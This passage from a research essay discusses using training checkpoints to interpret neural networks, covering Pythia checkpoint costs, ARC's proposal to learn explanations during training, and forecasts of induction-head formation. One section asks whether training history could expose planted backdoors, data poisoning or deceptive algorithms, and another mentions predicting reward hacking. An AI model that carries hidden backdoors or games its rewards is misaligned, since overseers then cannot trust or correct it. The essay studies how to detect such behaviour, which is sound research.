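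This calculation assumes that nobody corrects the explanation during training. But every checkpoint is a working network, so researchers can test the explanation against the network itself, not just against their previous explanation. If they fix half of the remaining error at each checkpoint, accuracy levels off at about 99% instead of falling to 21%.

The most important check on an explanation is a fresh set of tests on the final network. An explanation that correctly predicts the results of 95% of new ablations there is equally good whether it came from 153 revisions or a lucky guess. The tests can still miss behaviour that none of them covers, and a low score does not show when the explanation went wrong. Checkpoints can help find when. If a claim was true early in training and false from some point on, researchers can test it at the middle checkpoint, then at the middle of the half where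 the change occurred, and so on. With 154 checkpoints, finding where the claim first failed takes about eight tests.

### Which checkpoints exist and what they cost

Pythia's checkpoints are closest together at the start of training. They cover the untrained network, steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then every 1,000 steps starting at step 1,000. This spacing suits the rapid early changes, but it leaves a gap of 488 steps between steps 512 and 1,000, just when induction heads form.

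The gaps can be much wider in other models. In the checkpoints Howe used for OLMo-2, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, a previous-token head had begun to form by 1 billion tokens, but the ability to continue repeated sequences was present only at the 21-billion-token checkpoint. A Pythia model takes about 9,500 steps to train on the 20 billion tokens in between.

Checkpoints take up fairly little storage. At two bytes per weight, all 154 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B take up about 2.1 terabytes, and 154 checkpoints of a model with a trillion weights would take up about 308 terabytes. Restarting training from a checkpoint also requires the optimiser's stored values, usually two more numbers per weight. Even with these, checkpoints need far less storage than a record of how every piece of text changes every weight, which researchers estimated at 490 exabytes for a model the size of GPT-3.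 Storing 154 copies of that model at the precision used in that estimate, four bytes per weight, would take about 108 terabytes, over four million times less.

Analysis is the larger problem. Stecher's group trained SAEs on four layers at seven checkpoints, or 28 SAEs per model. Covering the same layers at every Pythia checkpoint would take 616. Other groups that tracked features or components across training used eight or 32 checkpoints. The published checkpoints therefore allow much closer study than researchers have attempted, except when a whole circuit forms between two consecutive checkpoints.

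### Learning the explanation alongside the model

People revising an explanation by hand during a large training run would quickly fall behind. Paul Christiano suggested in ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* (2022) that a program might keep up by searching for the explanation in parallel with the search for the model.

His example was a model that often predicts that a smiling face will appear on camera. A useful explanation has to distinguish a model that predicts a person will be there from one that predicts someone will tamper with the camera. It does not have to be readable, but he hoped that for GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, it might need no more than 175 billion parameters.

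The argument is easiest to follow for a simple kind of training that tries random changes to the weights and keeps those that lower the loss. Suppose a useful change takes 10 bits to specify, so that finding one takes about 1,000 tries. If the explanation needs a revision of at most 10 bits, finding that revision should take at most about 1,000 tries too. A program with a good explanation at step N could then find one for step N + 1 with about as much computation as the training step itself. Christiano thought the argument would probably extend to gradient descent if it worked for this simpler search, though gradient descent is harder to analyse.

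He also gave a reason why explanations can be larger than the things they explain. In the Game of Life, cells on a grid switch on and off according to rules that take perhaps 200 bits to write down, but explaining a regularity in the grid might require describing a particular pattern of 250 cells. A program that only made small revisions as the model changed would not find that pattern.

Christiano's answer was to count the computation needed to run the model as well as the computation needed to find it. For example, gliders, which are small patterns that travel across the grid, affect the statistics of a random grid only if it is large enough for them to appear often by chance. A program could therefore find them by searching with as much computation as it takes to run the grid. He conjectured that finding an explanation takes no more computation than finding and running the model, mainly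 because ARC had not found a clear counterexample.

The search also needs a formal test of whether an explanation is good, because without one there is no way to identify which revisions are improvements. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* acknowledged that ARC did not yet have an adequate notion of "explanation". The later goal of matching the accuracy of random sampling provides a more concrete test. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* assumes that a randomly initialised network has no learned structure, so estimating its average output requires no explanation. The explanation could then start empty and grow during training.

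This would be a more complete version of the checkpoint procedure, because the program could follow all 1,000 updates between two Pythia checkpoints. But it is still far from working on real models. ARC's *AlgZoo* describes models with fewer than 1,500 parameters as "uninterpreted" in its title. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano gave ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. He also thought that if the approach fails, there is a significant chance of finding out within 6–12 months.

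### Can history reveal what the final weights conceal?

If the approach works, ARC hopes to use it to describe a model's algorithms as it trains and flag deceptive ones. The researchers who recorded every weight update in the 2023 toy experiment argued that watching training might be the only way to catch some dangerous behaviour. Cryptographers have shown that someone can plant a backdoor, a hidden response to a secret trigger, that no efficient test can find in the finished network. If training itself produced something similar, it might be detectable only by watching it form.

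A hidden structure may indeed be easier to recognise before it is complete. But the argument, like ARC's worst-case argument about scrambled programs, doesn't show that ordinary training hides anything so well. It also doesn't show that the intermediate steps would be readable. If someone planted a backdoor by editing the weights directly, the training record would contain a change that didn't follow from the training data. If they poisoned the training data instead, every update would follow correctly from the data, and an observer would still have to work out what the updates were building.

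Gradual growth is a more general problem. Suppose a dangerous structure's effect grows by the same amount at each of 143,000 steps. Between checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, it grows by only 0.7% of its final size. If measurement error is 1%, comparing neighbouring checkpoints would not reliably detect the growth. Comparing checkpoints further apart would make it easier to detect, but many other things would have changed too, so the observer would lose the advantage of having little to explain.

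Training history can reveal simpler kinds of concealment. When fine-tuning hides an ability under a thin "wrapper", a checkpoint from before fine-tuning would show researchers what to look for in the final network. But the ability is still in the final weights, and in small models a little more training brought it back.

### What researchers found with and without checkpoints

Several findings depended on access to the training process, including the link between syntactic attention and grammar in BERT and the early importance of class-selective neurons in image classifiers. The smeared-key experiment on induction heads did too, because it involved changing how the heads formed.

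These findings mostly explain how a network developed. Researchers have often worked out what a network computes without using its history. They found the trigonometric algorithm for modular addition in a final checkpoint, and they corrected earlier claims about induction heads by ablating finished models more carefully. Research on training often starts from such results. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers typically design progress measures by analysing a finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints.

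The multigram circuit is a less clear case. Wang and colleagues found it by tracking the LLC of individual attention heads during training, which helped because they didn't have to specify in advance what kind of head they were looking for. But Barez and colleagues report that heads of the same type had similar final LLCs as well as similar curves, so an analysis of the final values might have found the same groups. The neuron linked to "war" in the 2023 experiment is a better example of training history helping to identify a function, though a thorough set of ablations would probably have identified it too.

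None of these studies gave both approaches equal effort. A fair test would give two teams the same network, time and computing power. One team would get only the final weights, while the other would also get checkpoints and have to analyse them within the same limits. Both would then predict the results of new ablations on the final network. Models as small as those in ARC's collection would make this practical, because saving 1,500 weights at each of a million steps takes about 6 gigabytes.

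### Comparing history with the current state

*When does a network's training history predict its future learning* (Hofmann and Mäder, 2026) made a direct comparison of this kind, but for predicting how a network would learn rather than explaining how it works. In principle, the current weights, the optimiser's stored values and the upcoming data determine what the network learns next, so history could help only if the current state is hard to interpret.

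In one study, researchers trained small networks on 12 tasks in a row, then on a task shared by all the networks. At four checkpoints, they copied each network, trained the copy on a new task for 100 steps and measured how quickly its loss fell. One model predicted this speed from 748 measurements of the current checkpoint. A second model used the same measurements and a short summary of the network's training history.

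Adding the history made the predictions 21.4% worse, although the 90% confidence interval ran from 91.9% worse to 8.1% better. Overfitting probably caused much of the decline, because there were only 24 histories to learn from. Adding a simpler summary of the history made almost no difference. The test included only six histories, and Hofmann and Mäder calculated that reliably detecting a 10% improvement would take roughly 200 to 275. Their measure of future learning also failed its first reliability checks, and passed only after they used stronger manipulations and more repeats. The result is therefore weak evidence against a large benefit and little evidence either way about a small one.

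Training history did help in their second experiment, which involved 1,560 training runs on 13 families of mathematical functions. They tried to predict a network's error at the end of training, which lasted up to 240 epochs. The table shows the average error of these predictions on a logarithmic scale, and lower is better.

| Basis for the prediction | After 12 epochs | After 24 epochs | After 48 epochs |
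|---|---|---|---|
| Assume that the current error will not change | 0.680 | 0.496 | 0.319 |
| Latest measurements | 0.545 | 0.434 | 0.378 |
| Short summary of the run so far | 0.474 | 0.392 | 0.316 |

After 12 epochs, predictions based on the training history were 30.3% better than predictions that assumed no further change. By 48 epochs, neither was clearly better. Hofmann and Mäder concluded that history helped only while the current state was still a poor predictor of the outcome, though they formed this interpretation after seeing the results.

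Monin (2026), in *Prospective Prediction of OOD Degradation from Source-Side Training Dynamics*, found a larger role for history. Monin predicted when networks that had learned a shortcut would later fail on unfamiliar kinds of data, using only measurements from the familiar kind. Summaries of how these measurements had changed over time were much more informative than their current values. One likely reason for the difference is that Hofmann and Mäder used 748 measurements of the current state, which left less for history to add than Monin's few, such as the network's confidence.

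If the same pattern holds for explanations, checkpoints should help most when researchers can't yet read much from the final weights. As tools for analysing finished networks improve, training history would become less useful, at least for explaining what those networks compute.

### Predicting a change before it happens

Explaining a change after seeing it is much easier than predicting it. Barez and colleagues judge that nearly all the evidence for early warning signs inside networks is retrospective. Researchers already knew when the ability appeared, and they looked back for something that had changed first. The evidence for the local learning coefficient (LLC) is also retrospective, and nobody has yet shown that the LLC can predict a transition in advance.

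There are some exceptions, although many of them predict outcomes without explaining them. Biderman and colleagues cite a 2023 finding that a model's own intermediate checkpoints predict which texts it will memorise better than smaller finished models do. This helps developers who want to stop a model from memorising private text, but it doesn't compare checkpoints with the final weights. Barez and colleagues describe a 2026 study that used measurements from reinforcement learning, such as how varied a model's answers were, to predict reward hacking, in which a model gets high rewards while the quality people care about falls. The predictor ranked a case of future reward hacking above another case about 82% of the time.

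*Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry* (2026) studied whether early measurements from a single run of an image classifier could predict its final accuracy and risk of failure. It interprets the results as evidence that the internal state of training contains useful information beyond the loss and accuracy. But Biderman and colleagues point out that people can predict an outcome by fitting a curve to past runs without understanding what causes that outcome.

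Howe's study is a more relevant exception, because its forecasts relied on a known mechanism. The study is a single-author preprint, but Howe publicly fixed the rules before collecting the test data. In 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in their random seed, the ability to continue repeated sequences appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. It typically appeared 975 steps after a previous-token head reached a certain strength. A rule based on the training loss ranked the runs just as well, but typically gave only 50 steps of warning.

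Howe then predicted that the ability would appear 825 to 1,125 steps after the previous-token signal. The prediction was correct for all 10 new runs of a wider model trained on less repetitive data, and for 9 of 10 runs on a different artificial language. There were no false alarms in the runs that could not learn induction because their data had no repetition or they had only one layer.

The rule failed in a language designed to defeat it, where knowing the previous token was useful for reasons other than induction. Previous-token heads formed even when the network could not learn induction, and the rule wrongly predicted induction in all 10 such runs. Requiring early signs of copying as well as the previous-token signal removed these false alarms. The same problem could arise in real language models, because the previous token is useful in ordinary text too.

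The delay also depended on the training settings. Halving the learning rate made it 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size had a similar effect. Howe replaced the fixed delay with a proportional rule, in which the ability appears at about 1.19 times the step of the warning. If the warning comes at step 5,000, the ability should appear at about step 5,950. This rule was right for all five runs in another blind test.

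Public checkpoints could not provide the same test for larger models. The Pythia models Howe examined all acquired induction at the same published checkpoint, so there was no variation to predict. The 50 runs van der Wal and colleagues analysed include different seeds, but their checkpoints would probably be too far apart to show small differences in timing. Developers could save checkpoints more often, but this method also requires knowing which structure to watch. Researchers knew this for induction heads from earlier studies of how the circuit works and develops, but they would first have to find the precursor of an unfamiliar dangerous ability.
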